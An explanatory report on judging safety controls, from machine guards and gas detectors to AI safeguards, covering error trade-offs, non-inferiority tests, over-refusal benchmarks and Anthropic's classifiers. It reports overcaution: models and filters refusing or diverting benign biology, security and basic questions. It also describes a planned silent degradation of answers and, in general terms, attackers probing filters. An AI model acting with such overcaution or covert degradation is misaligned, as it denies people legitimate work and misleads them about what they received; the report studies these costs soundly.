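# How to assess a safety control: whether the system still works, whether protection lasts, and what new risks appear

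## What a safety control is and what an assessment has to show

A safety control is any device, procedure or design feature that people add to a system to prevent a harmful event or to limit its effects. Examples include machine guards, air bags, smoke alarms, pressure relief valves and the filters that AI companies apply to a chatbot's answers. Engineers also use the older terms "barrier", "protective measure", "layer of protection" and "defence", depending mostly on the industry.

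Assessing a safety control means finding out how it affects both the danger and the system around it. The assessment has to show whether the protected system can still do its job, whether the protection lasts over the years and as conditions change, and whether the control creates new hazards. Most of the methods for doing this come from factories, chemical plants, oil platforms and medical devices, and only some of them work well for AI systems.

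### Hazard, risk and the guard on a saw

A table saw's spinning blade is a hazard, which the international machinery standard ISO 12100 defines as a potential source of harm. (The text is free to read as Department of Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), which is identical to the 2010 international edition.) The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. On a table saw, the harm can be as severe as a lost finger. Its probability depends on how often hands come near the blade, how often something goes wrong there, such as a jam or a slip, and whether the operator has a chance to pull away in time. A saw in a locked, empty workshop has the same hazard as a saw in use but hardly any risk.

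A guard covers the blade, which stays as sharp as before, and makes it less likely that a hand will reach it. Guards therefore come second in the standard's order of preference. Designers should first try to remove the hazard by changing the machine itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. A feature of the machine itself will probably keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. The risk that remains after all three steps is called the residual risk. On the saw, it includes the risk from the stretch of blade that has to stay exposed so that wood can pass.

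An absence of accidents does not show how large that residual risk is. The standard warns designers not to infer low risk from it, and assumes that an unprotected hazard will eventually hurt someone.

OSHA's *Additional Safety Considerations*, guidance from the US workplace safety agency, lists minimum requirements for any machine guard. The guard must keep hands and arms off the moving parts. It must be firmly attached and durable enough for normal use. It must create no new hazards and must not interfere with the work. A welded steel box enclosing a saw blade would meet the first two requirements but make the saw unusable. A cover with a jagged edge would let the saw run but could cut the operator.

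### The function and the thing that performs it

For a long time, there was no agreed vocabulary for describing controls. In the early 2000s, Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority required oil companies to know which barriers they had and what each one was for, but it had not defined "barrier", and specialists disagreed about the meaning. In *Safety barriers*, Sklet (2006) surveyed the literature across several industries, found no common terminology and proposed one. Duijm (2017) describes Sklet's definition as often cited.

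Its most useful part is the distinction between a barrier function and a barrier system. The function is the job, preferably described with a verb and a noun, such as "close flow" or "stop engine". The system is whatever does the job, which may be hardware, software, people following a procedure, or a mixture. Several systems can perform the same function, and a system can perform more than one function. A system also has elements that cannot do the job alone. If any two of a platform's three gas detectors are enough to raise the alarm, one dead detector doesn't mean the function has failed.

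Sklet uses "barrier" only for things that act directly on the course of an accident. He uses "risk influencing factors" for things that affect how well a barrier performs, such as an inspector's skill or the regular testing of gas detectors. Without a distinction like this, almost everything in an organisation would count as a barrier. The distinction is also useful for AI, where a filter that blocks an answer is a control and the company's policy on how often to update the filter is a risk influencing factor.

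Barrier functions fall into three types. Prevention makes a hazardous event less likely, control limits how far the event spreads or how long it lasts, and mitigation reduces its effects. For a gas leak on an oil platform, a leak test before start-up is prevention, a shutdown that cuts off the gas supply is control, and escape routes are mitigation. The type depends on which event the analyst starts from, so an assessor has to name the event before classifying the barrier function. In Sklet's example, a shutdown that protects against overpressure is prevention if the event is a gas release, but control if the event is the overpressure itself.

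AI safeguards fit this scheme fairly well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three groups. The first changes the model itself. Developers remove harmful material from the training data, train the model on human ratings of its answers, train it to withstand attempts at misuse, or try to suppress a dangerous ability it has already learned ("unlearning"). The second group is added around the model and operates while people use it. It includes filters on requests and answers, monitors that look for signs of misuse or check the model's written reasoning, human approval of decisions, and sandboxes, which keep an AI agent from acting directly on the outside world. The third group helps outsiders trace what AI has produced, through watermarks, metadata and detectors of AI-generated content. In Sklet's terms, "withhold weapon instructions"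 is a function, and a model trained to refuse and a separate filter are two systems for performing it.

### What makes a control good

Engineers who knew what a control was for still needed criteria for judging whether it was a good one. An early set comes from Taylor, who wrote in Danish in 1988 about weapons safety. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel summarised the discussion in a 2004 book, and Sklet reproduces his summary, which has four headings.

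Adequacy means that the control can prevent every accident within the design basis, the range of events that the designers planned for. Adequacy also requires that later changes to the plant not exceed what the control can handle, as could happen if someone fits a bigger pump but keeps the old relief valve. Availability means that the control can detect every signal it needs. An active control, one that has to sense something and respond, must also fail to a safe state and either test itself or be tested regularly. Robustness means that the control withstands extreme events such as fire and flood, that it does not disable another control when it acts, and that no single cause can disable two controls.

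The fourth heading is specificity, which means that activating the control must not lead to other accidents and that the control "shall not destroy that which it protects". Unlike the first three headings, which are about whether the control works, specificity is about what else happens when it does.

Other lists followed. A European research project on major industrial accidents, ARAMIS, judged barriers by effectiveness, response time and level of confidence. Norway's petroleum regulator used functionality, reliability and robustness. Sklet drew on these and recommended five attributes in 2006:

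- functionality or effectiveness, the ability to perform the specified function under given technical, environmental and operational conditions;
- reliability or availability, the ability to do so on demand, or for as long as the need lasts;
- response time, from the deviation that should trigger the control to the moment when it has done its job;
- robustness, the ability to keep working under the loads of the accident itself;
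- the triggering event or condition, which is outside the control but which an assessor needs to know in order to understand when the control will act.

Sklet distinguishes reliability from effectiveness with the example of an emergency shutdown valve. A valve that closes every time an operator calls for it but leaks some gas when closed is perfectly reliable but not fully effective. For gas detectors, effectiveness depends on their number, type and placement, which determine how much of the escaping gas reaches a detector. Reliability is the chance that a detector gives a signal when gas reaches it.

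The five attributes do not cover specificity. Sklet names "introduction of new hazards" as an adverse effect of barriers, along with higher costs and the need for maintenance, and writes that a total analysis should address all of these. The paper does not discuss them further, which is reasonable for a paper about terminology. But an engineer who assessed only the five attributes could give the highest rating to a control that injures people every time it operates.

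This report uses two of Sklet's terms differently. In his list, "functionality" means that the control does its own task. Here it means that the protected system can still do its activity with the control in place, and "effectiveness" covers Sklet's sense. In his example of a pipe on an oil platform, the pipe's essential function of carrying oil and gas falls under functionality as used here, and its barrier function of keeping them from escaping falls under effectiveness. "Robustness" also has a wider meaning here than in Sklet's list. It includes ordinary changes of conditions and the passage of time as well as the violence of an accident.

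### Two ways to be wrong

A control that has to act can go wrong in two ways. It can fail to act when there is danger. Engineers call the chance of this the probability of failure on demand, where a "demand" is an occasion when someone or something needs the control. It can also act when there is no danger. This is a false activation, which process engineers call a spurious trip and people who build filters call a false positive. When an AI system refuses a legitimate request because a safeguard misjudged it, the error is usually called over-refusal.

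Industry has a standard scale for the first kind of error. IEC 61511, a standard for the process industries, sets four safety integrity levels, and each step up cuts the permitted probability that a control fails when needed by a factor of ten. Controls that work continuously are not called on at separate times, so the standard limits their rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. The figures below are from Sklet.

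| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous operation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 0.0000001 to 0.00000001 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 0.00000001 to 0.000000001 |

For example, suppose that pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and that the shutdown system fails on one demand in fifty (0.02, so level 1). The system will then fail to respond to a dangerous rise about once in 500 years.

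The scale covers only reliability, so it is easy to read too much into it. A level 2 control might fail to act on 0.5 per cent of demands and, when it does act, stop nine accidents in ten. The share of accidents that get through is then 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1, or slightly over 10 per cent. Nearly all of that share comes from the control's limited effectiveness, so raising the control to level 4 would barely change it.

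The bands also set no limit on false activation. A shutdown valve welded shut always stops the flow, so its probability of failure on demand is zero, but the plant can never run. Sklet mentions one measure that would detect this problem, the spurious trip rate, which a Norwegian reliability method uses to quantify lost production.

Reducing missed detections often increases false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose two gas detectors each miss one leak in ten and give one false alarm a year, and their faults are independent. If either detector can trigger a shutdown, the pair misses only one leak in a hundred, but the plant has about two false shutdowns a year. If both must agree, false shutdowns nearly disappear, but the pair misses 19 leaks in a hundred. Which arrangement is better depends on the consequences of a missed leak and of an unnecessary shutdown, including any danger from the shutdown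 itself.

The same vocabulary applies to AI safeguards, since a filter can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. The numbers transfer less well because pressure in a tank does not adapt to a valve's weaknesses, while people who want to misuse an AI system look for requests that get past its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers repair the weaknesses they know of while attackers find new ones. A failure rate measured on a fixed set of requests therefore applies only to that set, and it probably understates how often a determined attacker will succeed. Bengio and colleagues' summary table of safeguards grades effectiveness in words and gives no probabilities of failure.

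### What two standards already require

Sklet's attributes may not include side effects, but standards for machines and medical devices have long included them. ISO 12100 treats function as part of safety, so a safe machine is one that can perform its intended function throughout its life cycle once designers have adequately reduced the risk.

Clause 5.6.2 of the standard, in the Department of Standards Malaysia edition, sets out when a risk reduction is adequate. The designer must have considered all operating conditions and all the ways in which people intervene in the machine, such as clearing a jam, and must have properly addressed any new hazards that the protective measures introduce. The measures must not "adversely affect the operator's working conditions or the usability of the machine". These requirements cover all three tests. The clause also requires that risks are reduced to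 the lowest practicable level, that users are warned about the remaining risks and that the measures are compatible with one another. It includes little about the passage of time, but clause 5.5.3.7 covers whether users will be able to maintain the protective measures in the condition that protection requires.

The three are not equally important. The standard requires designers to consider four factors in a fixed order: the safety of the machine, its ability to perform its function, its usability, and its cost. Safety comes before function, but the standard also warns that users may bypass measures that hinder the intended use, so sacrificing function can make the machine less safe.

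The clause gives no measure for "adversely affect" or "properly addressed", so the designer has to decide how much slower a guarded machine may run and how thoroughly to search for new hazards.

ISO 12100 has been under revision for several years. IBF Solutions, a company that sells risk assessment software, reports in its running account *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* that the first draft failed a vote at European level and the second failed at ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, in late 2025. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a third draft on 20 July 2026, according to Certifico's *Informazione tecnica HSE* (2026). The 2010 text stands until a new edition appears. One dispute is over the term "tolerable risk". CEN-CENELEC explains in *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* that the term is common internationally, but European Union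 machinery law uses "residual risk" instead. The third draft replaces "protective measure" with "risk reduction measure" and extends the scope to the effects of AI and cyber threats on machine safety. IBF Solutions regards this draft as essentially an editorial revision and lists no change to the criteria in clause 5.6.2 among the main changes.

For medical devices, the corresponding standard is ISO 14971, published as ISO's *Medical devices* (2019). BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a summary from the British standards body, gives examples of controls, including covers that prevent electric shock, lead aprons and alarms. Clause 7.2 of the standard requires the manufacturer to verify separately that the control is in place and that it is effective. Checking effectiveness can include tests with users, but sometimes an ordinary performance test is enough. For example,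 the measured dose accuracy of a drug injector can show that its dosing controls work.

Clause 7.5 then requires the manufacturer to review whether the controls have introduced new hazards or hazardous situations, and whether they have changed the risks it had already estimated. The second question is easy to overlook, but a control can make an existing hazard worse without creating a new one. Any new or increased risk goes back through the same process of estimation and control. After the device is on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting information and checking whether its earlier judgements of risk still hold. This requirement supports the test of whether protection lasts more strongly than ISO 12100 does.

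ISO 14971 has no counterpart to the usability line in the machinery standard, but it accounts for the device's ability to do its job in two other ways. Manufacturers weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits of the intended use, and a control that makes a device less useful reduces those benefits. The list of characteristics that affect safety can also include clinical performance. For example, an infusion pump that stops whenever it suspects an air bubble in the line protects the patient from one injury, but if the patient needs the drug without interruption, each false stop can cause another.

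## Testing whether the system can still do its job

An assessor can test how much a safety control interferes with a system's job by having people do the system's normal work without the control and then with it, and measuring how much worse the results get. For example, when an infusion pump stops for a bubble that isn't there, the patient loses some treatment, and the manufacturer can measure how much. The same method works for a saw guard, a gas alarm or a filter on a chatbot. The hard parts are choosing which work to measure and deciding beforehand how much loss would be too much.

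### Comparing the system with and without the control

The assessor starts by listing the tasks the system exists to do. For a table saw, the list should include cutting long boards, but also cutting narrow strips and shallow grooves, where a guard gets in the way most. Rare tasks belong on the list if somebody depends on them. A hospital can learn little from a pump's record with routine fluids about whether the pump can deliver a heart drug without interruption.

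Next, the assessor measures the same tasks without the control. Without this baseline, the assessor would blame the control for failures that would have happened anyway. If running without protection is too dangerous, the assessor can use a simulator or run the control in "shadow" mode, where it records when it would have acted but does nothing. Shadow mode gives a good count of false activations, but it can't show how people react to them because nobody experiences any.

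Then the same people, or a comparable group, do the tasks with the control in place, and the assessor compares the loss in performance with a limit. The assessor has to set that limit before anyone sees the results, because people who have already paid for the control are likely to accept a loss of, say, 4 per cent. Hauge and Øien (2016), in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, recommend the same order for the protection itself, with designers setting performance requirements for each barrier and operators verifying them later. They don't cover regularity of production, so an assessor who cares about it has to write a separate requirement.

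Statisticians call this kind of comparison a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a stated margin. Let p₀ be the success rate without the control, p₁ the success rate with it, and Δ the largest loss the assessor will accept. The assessor assumes that the loss is too big (p₀ − p₁ ≥ Δ) unless the data show otherwise. The assessor then calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss, roughly the range of true values that fit the data. The control passes if the whole interval lies below Δ.

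An ordinary significance test starts from the opposite assumption, that the control makes no difference, and this can mislead. Suppose that people complete 90 per cent of tasks without a control and 88 per cent with it, and that the largest acceptable loss is 5 points. With 200 tasks in each condition, the interval for the loss runs from −4 to +8 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but the control fails the non-inferiority test because the true loss could be as high as 8 points. With 2,000 tasks in each condition, the interval shrinks to between 0.1 and 3.9 points, so the difference is statistically significant and the control passes. Because a small, careless trial will nearly always find "no significant loss", that finding shouldn't be accepted as evidence that a control is harmless.

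The assessor should measure delay, resource use and availability as well as task success. A control can leave every task achievable and still make each one slower. The assessor should record the worst delays too, because an average hides them. Resource use includes energy, maintenance, staff time and, for AI, computing. Availability is the share of time during which the system can be used at all.

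Each of these measures needs a separate figure for every important group of users. Suppose biologists send 1 per cent of a chatbot's requests, and its filter wrongly blocks 40 per cent of their requests but only 0.1 per cent of other users' requests. The average is about 0.5 per cent, which most companies would be content to publish, even though the chatbot is too unreliable for many biologists to use.

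### Missed dangers and spurious trips

Process plants measure one kind of lost function directly with the spurious trip rate, the number of times per year that a safety system shuts equipment down without cause. The rate is annual because a false shutdown can happen whenever the plant is running, whereas the probability of failure on demand applies only to moments of danger. If a plant has two spurious trips a year and each restart takes 36 hours, it loses 72 hours of production, or 0.8 per cent of the year. Operators who have seen many false alarms also tend to stop believing them, and this effect is harder to quantify.

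A single figure for both kinds of error doesn't show how often each occurs, although vendors often try to combine them. A textbook chapter on metrics in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* gives the example of a valve that fails once every ten years. If 90 per cent of its failures leave it stuck open when it should close, it will fail dangerously about once in 11 years and cause a needless shutdown about once a century. Reversing the percentages swaps those two rates but leaves the overall rate at one failure in ten years.

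The textbook also warns about the word "availability", partly because every figure above 99 per cent sounds impressive. A system with 99 per cent availability is down for about 88 hours a year, while one with 99.99 per cent availability is down for less than an hour.

Engineers call combining detectors "voting", as with the pair of gas detectors described earlier. Adding a second detector reduces either missed dangers or false activations but increases the other, while adding a third can reduce both. Suppose that each detector misses 1 per cent of dangers and falsely activates in 1 per cent of safe cases, and that the errors are independent.

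| Arrangement | Missed dangers | False activations |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% |
| Two detectors, either may act | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two detectors, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three detectors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

For two detectors, the smaller figure is 0.01 × 0.01 and the larger is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99. With three detectors and a majority vote, an error needs at least two wrong detectors. Exactly two can be wrong in three ways, and all three can be wrong in one, so the chance is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

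Two-out-of-three voting reduces both missed dangers and false activations by a factor of more than 30 compared with a single detector, but it needs two more detectors. Compared with two-out-of-three voting, letting either of two detectors act lowers the miss rate by another 0.0198 percentage points but raises the false activation rate by 1.96 points, which is 99 times as much. With one dangerous case for every 999 safe ones, a missed danger would therefore have to be about 99,000 times as harmful as a false activation before letting either detector act became the better choice. This is probably one reason two-out-of-three voting is so common in process plants.

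All of this arithmetic assumes independence, and real detectors that share a design, a location or a maintenance crew often fail together.

### When the danger is rare

The balance between the two errors also depends on how common danger is. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests a day, lets 5 through, and blocks about 50,000 legitimate ones. About one in every 527 requests it blocks is harmful.

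By Bayes' rule, the harmful share of blocked requests is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of requests that are harmful, s is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. Raising s from 95 to 100 per cent would stop 5 more harmful requests a day but would not reduce the 50,000 false blocks. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the filter could block only about one harmless request in 105,000.

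Overall accuracy is a particularly bad measure here, because a filter that never blocked anything would classify 99.999 per cent of requests correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for this filter.

Whether 50,000 false blocks are acceptable depends on what the 95 harmful requests could have led to. Many people would accept them if one of those requests could have helped somebody make a biological weapon, but blocking so many legitimate requests would be unreasonable if the harmful ones were only for rude poems. The calculation gives only the ratio, about 526 legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one stopped. The least certain input is usually p, because nobody can count the harmful requests a service receives without already having a good way to recognise them.

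A low rate of false blocks per request can also affect a large share of jobs, because an AI agent may make hundreds of calls to a model during one job. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of calls at random, a job of 200 calls has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false block. At 0.05 per cent, the chance is still nearly 10 per cent.

### Over-refusal benchmarks

To measure false activation in AI models, researchers mostly use harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. A model that has learned to refuse requests containing "how to kill" may refuse this one too.

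The best-known prompt sets are XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest consists of harmless prompts built to resemble unsafe ones, along with unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that language models produced at large scale by rewriting harmful ones. Researchers often use only part of a set. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 hand-filtered prompts from OR-Bench, covering ten sensitive categories.

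Ordinary tests of ability don't detect this problem. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compared several defences against misuse, including Self-Reminder and RPO. These two caused refusals on fewer than 1 per cent of standard science, mathematics and programming questions, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points respectively. An assessor who tested only the standard questions would have passed both. The baseline also matters, because the undefended model already refused 12 per cent of the XSTest prompts. The paper's proposed defence refused 15.6 per cent, so it added about 4 points.

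Leading models now do so well on the older over-refusal sets that these sets have become less useful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, with little room left for improvement. These results are weak evidence that over-refusal has nearly disappeared, because developers have known the prompts for years and can train against them. The prompts also rely on alarming words in ways that don't resemble the work of a virologist, who uses such words in their literal sense.

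Specialist material gives very different results. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models from the AI company Anthropic on screening a mix of toxin and benign biological sequences, and recorded how often each model refused to do the task at all.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

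A single score doesn't show protection and loss of function separately. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are hard to tell apart on toxins because their uncertainty ranges overlap, but Sonnet 5 refused benign sequences nearly six times as often. Haiku 4.5 caused no loss of function by this measure, but it also gave no protection.

### What counts as a refusal

A refusal rate also depends on how researchers classify replies that neither help fully nor decline. Their rules differ more than a reader would guess from the percentages alone.

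*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* counts both direct and indirect refusals. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) puts ambiguous replies, such as requests for clarification, in a third category, which counts towards the total but not as refusals. If a model gives 100 replies to harmless prompts, of which 10 are refusals and 20 are ambiguous, its refusal rate is 10 per cent under that rule. The rate would be 12.5 per cent if the researchers dropped the ambiguous replies from the total, and 30 per cent if they counted them as refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* counts a reply as a refusal only when two AI judges from different model families both classify it as one. This both-must-agree rule produces few false reports of refusal but misses some real ones.

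Partial answers are the hardest to assess. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades replies on a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a shutdown that blocks even safe related questions and may include a lecture. The second step is a soft refusal, which can mean hedging, leaving out key details, or declining the exact request while offering a useful alternative. The alternative might satisfy the user, but leaving out a key detail could be worse than a plain refusal because the user may not notice.

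*UpSafe°C* (2025) shows how much can depend on partial refusals. It compares its own safety method with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, using about 1,000 hard prompts from OR-Bench. The proposed method fully refused 30 per cent of prompts, against 40 per cent for fine-tuning, but full compliance was almost the same, at 60 and 59 per cent. Most of the difference was in partial refusals, which made up nearly 10 per cent of replies, against 1 per cent for fine-tuning. The gain in usefulness therefore depends largely on whether those replies helped. Their median length was 2,227 characters, compared with 2,787 for a full answer and 48 for a full refusal, but length doesn't show whether a reply was useful. The paper recommends evaluating partial refusals separately, and the natural way to do that is to check whether the user could complete the task with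 the reply.

### The running costs of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more figures than most companies on the drawbacks of its safeguards. Its "constitutional classifiers" are separate AI systems that monitor conversations with its Claude models and block dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The early versions targeted content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

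The first version of the constitutional classifiers, in early 2025, raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers estimated the computing figure from the average amount of text the classifiers would have to read and write in 1,000 random exchanges from real use. This is a reasonable way to budget for computing, but it doesn't measure delay.

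Anthropic described the 0.38-point rise in refusals as not statistically significant. The news site NeuronFeed reports a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the rise amounts to 19 extra refusals. If the normal refusal rate was 2 per cent and there were two separate samples of that size, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of nearly 1 point. A company that had set a limit of half a point in advance could not have concluded that the classifiers met it.

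The next version tackled both problems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic developed it in stages. Anthropic first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads each answer together with the request. This gave better protection but used about 50 per cent more compute. Anthropic then added a lighter classifier that screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the heavier one. Because the lighter classifier refuses nothing itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In one trial design, it used a third as much compute as the heavier classifier and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. The pair therefore used about 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the heavier classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for roughly 77 per cent of that.

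Both stages must agree before the system blocks anything, which usually means that it misses more dangers. To counter this, Cunningham and colleagues made the first stage very sensitive, so that it flagged the vast majority of harmful examples from Anthropic's internal tests. In the final design, the first stage is a "probe", a small calculation on signals that the main model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

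The final system needed about 1 per cent more computing and had a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent. Applied to the 10 million daily requests in the earlier example, that would be about 5,000 false blocks a day, compared with 38,000 at the first version's rate. Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent drop, but the first version's 0.38 is the difference between refusals with and without the classifiers, while the 0.05 is the share of real traffic that the new system flagged in shadow mode. Because the two rates were measured differently, I would trust the direction of the change and the rough size of the reduction in computing more than the exact percentage.

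### Blocked biologists and security engineers

Those figures were for a narrow filter. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters, covering cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. When a filter fires, an older, weaker model (at first Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead. Anthropic reported that filters fired in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. A session contains many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with 0.05 per cent of traffic. If each session had 20 requests and the filters fired at random on 0.25 per cent of them, about 5 per cent of sessions would be affected.

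The filters affected some users more than others. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist lost access to the stronger model by asking "What is protein?" *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a research institute within the Gates Foundation, was switched to the weaker model on the first turn of essentially every session, even when he typed only a greeting. These anecdotes can't establish a rate, but they show that an average of 5 per cent can include people in one profession who are switched far more often.

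In tests covering Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, Anthropic reported that the model had "very low rates of over-refusal". Those tests didn't cover biology or the separate filters that were blocking biology requests. A biologist's request has to get past both the model and the filters, so the test has to cover the whole product.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model is still unsuitable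 for professional biology research. An average improvement of 85 per cent can therefore make little difference to the people with the most demanding work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, describes a better test for security work than a benchmark of alarming phrases. Anthropic sampled real security-related traffic, had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many the filters would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5, and Anthropic says it deliberately kept a wide safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could also expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allows the new model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the old one was not allowed to do. When a filter produces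 fewer false positives, an assessor should find out whether it became more accurate or its owner changed what it allows.

The same release allowed something close to a comparison with and without the control, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Fable scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 60.9 per cent. Security filters may have caused this 5.1-point gap even though the tasks have nothing to do with security, as the developer paddo (2026) argues in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. Anthropic itself says that interventions probably lowered Fable's scores. But chance alone could also produce the gap if the errors are as large as on a related benchmark, where Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model.

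Vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the continuation of this arrangement with the latest pair. Vetting addresses a problem that tuning cannot solve, because a filter that sees only the words has to treat a penetration tester and a criminal alike if they send the same request. Access programmes also cause delays and exclude some users, and these effects should be measured too.

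### Losses that never reach the log

Some interventions are harder to detect than a fallback, which produces a record. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5's answers worse, without telling the user, when requests seemed aimed at developing rival AI models. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. He also reports that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made these interventions visible. Under the original plan, refusal counts would have missed them, and a researcher comparing models could have unknowingly published wrong results.

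Blocks can also disrupt more than the request they stop. A tester who publishes as seconds0 found that a false block in Anthropic's coding tool appeared as a hard error, and warned that one such error could halt a whole job shared among several agents. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also reports sessions that stopped partway through a task. Evaluators would capture this loss by counting completed jobs, because a count of blocked requests records hours of wasted work as a single event.

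Users who give up on the system are the hardest loss to detect. Suppose that biologists send 10,000 of a service's million daily requests, and that a filter wrongly blocks half of them and no other requests. The false-block rate is 0.5 per cent. If four-fifths of the biologists then leave, the rate falls to 0.1 per cent, even though the filter has not changed. Tests on sampled traffic also miss the people who left, because they no longer send requests. To find them, an assessor has to follow a fixed group of users from before the control is introduced and ask those who stop using the service what they use instead.

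## Why people bypass controls that hinder their work

Some users who find a control too troublesome stop using the system, but others bypass the control. If a machine stops whenever its guard door opens, an operator who has to reach inside twenty times a day may disable the door switch. The guard then no longer protects the operator because it interfered with the work, and tests of an intact guard won't reveal this.

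Suppose a guard prevents 95 per cent of injuries while it is in place, but operators bypass it for a quarter of the machine's running time. If the danger were constant, the guard would prevent about 71 per cent of injuries. But operators tend to bypass guards for the jobs that bring their hands closest to the moving parts. If those jobs would account for half of all injuries on an unguarded machine, the guard prevents only about 48 per cent. A guard that prevents 80 per cent of injuries would protect people much better if nobody bypassed it.

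Clause 5.5.3.6 of ISO 12100 requires designers estimating risk to consider whether people can defeat a protective measure and what incentive they have to do so. Haghighi's 2020 doctoral thesis in engineering, *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery*, gives two of the causes the standard covers: the measure is difficult to use, or it disrupts production. A 2025 draft of the standard adds unreliability, since people have a reason to defeat a guard that keeps breaking down.

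Haghighi compiled 72 incentives to bypass controls from the research literature and sorted them into five groups: ergonomics (such as a poor view of the work), productivity (time pressure), the machine and its safeguards (an impractical guard), behaviour (habit) and the company's climate (managers who don't care). Designers and managers can change most of these without changing the operator.

### How often people defeat machine guards

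The best-known figures on bypassing come from Germany, where statutory accident insurers inspect workplaces as well as paying for injuries. Their inspectors kept hearing about serious accidents on machines with disabled guards, but accident statistics did not record tampering. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) therefore used two questionnaires to find out how common tampering was in metalworking companies and why people did it.

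For their first questionnaire, Apfeld and colleagues collected general estimates from 940 people. About 65 per cent were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other participants in training courses. On average, respondents thought that people had permanently or temporarily defeated just under 37 per cent of the protective devices on machines. Company safety specialists estimated just under a third. Haghighi divides the 37 per cent into 14 per cent permanent and 23 per cent temporary.

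A press release from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, gives the figure as 37 per cent of machines, but the figure in the full report is a share of devices. These shares can differ a lot. If operators disable one of the four guards on every machine in a workshop, they have defeated 25 per cent of the devices but affected 100 per cent of the machines.

Inspectors filled in the second questionnaire on site whenever they found a defeated device or an employee pointed one out. The 202 cases show why people tamper, but not how common tampering is, because the inspectors recorded only machines that had been tampered with. Operators most often mentioned faster work and a better view of the process. Among machines where people had defeated a device to run them automatically or set them up, roughly 30 to 40 per cent had no safe way to do the job with the device working.

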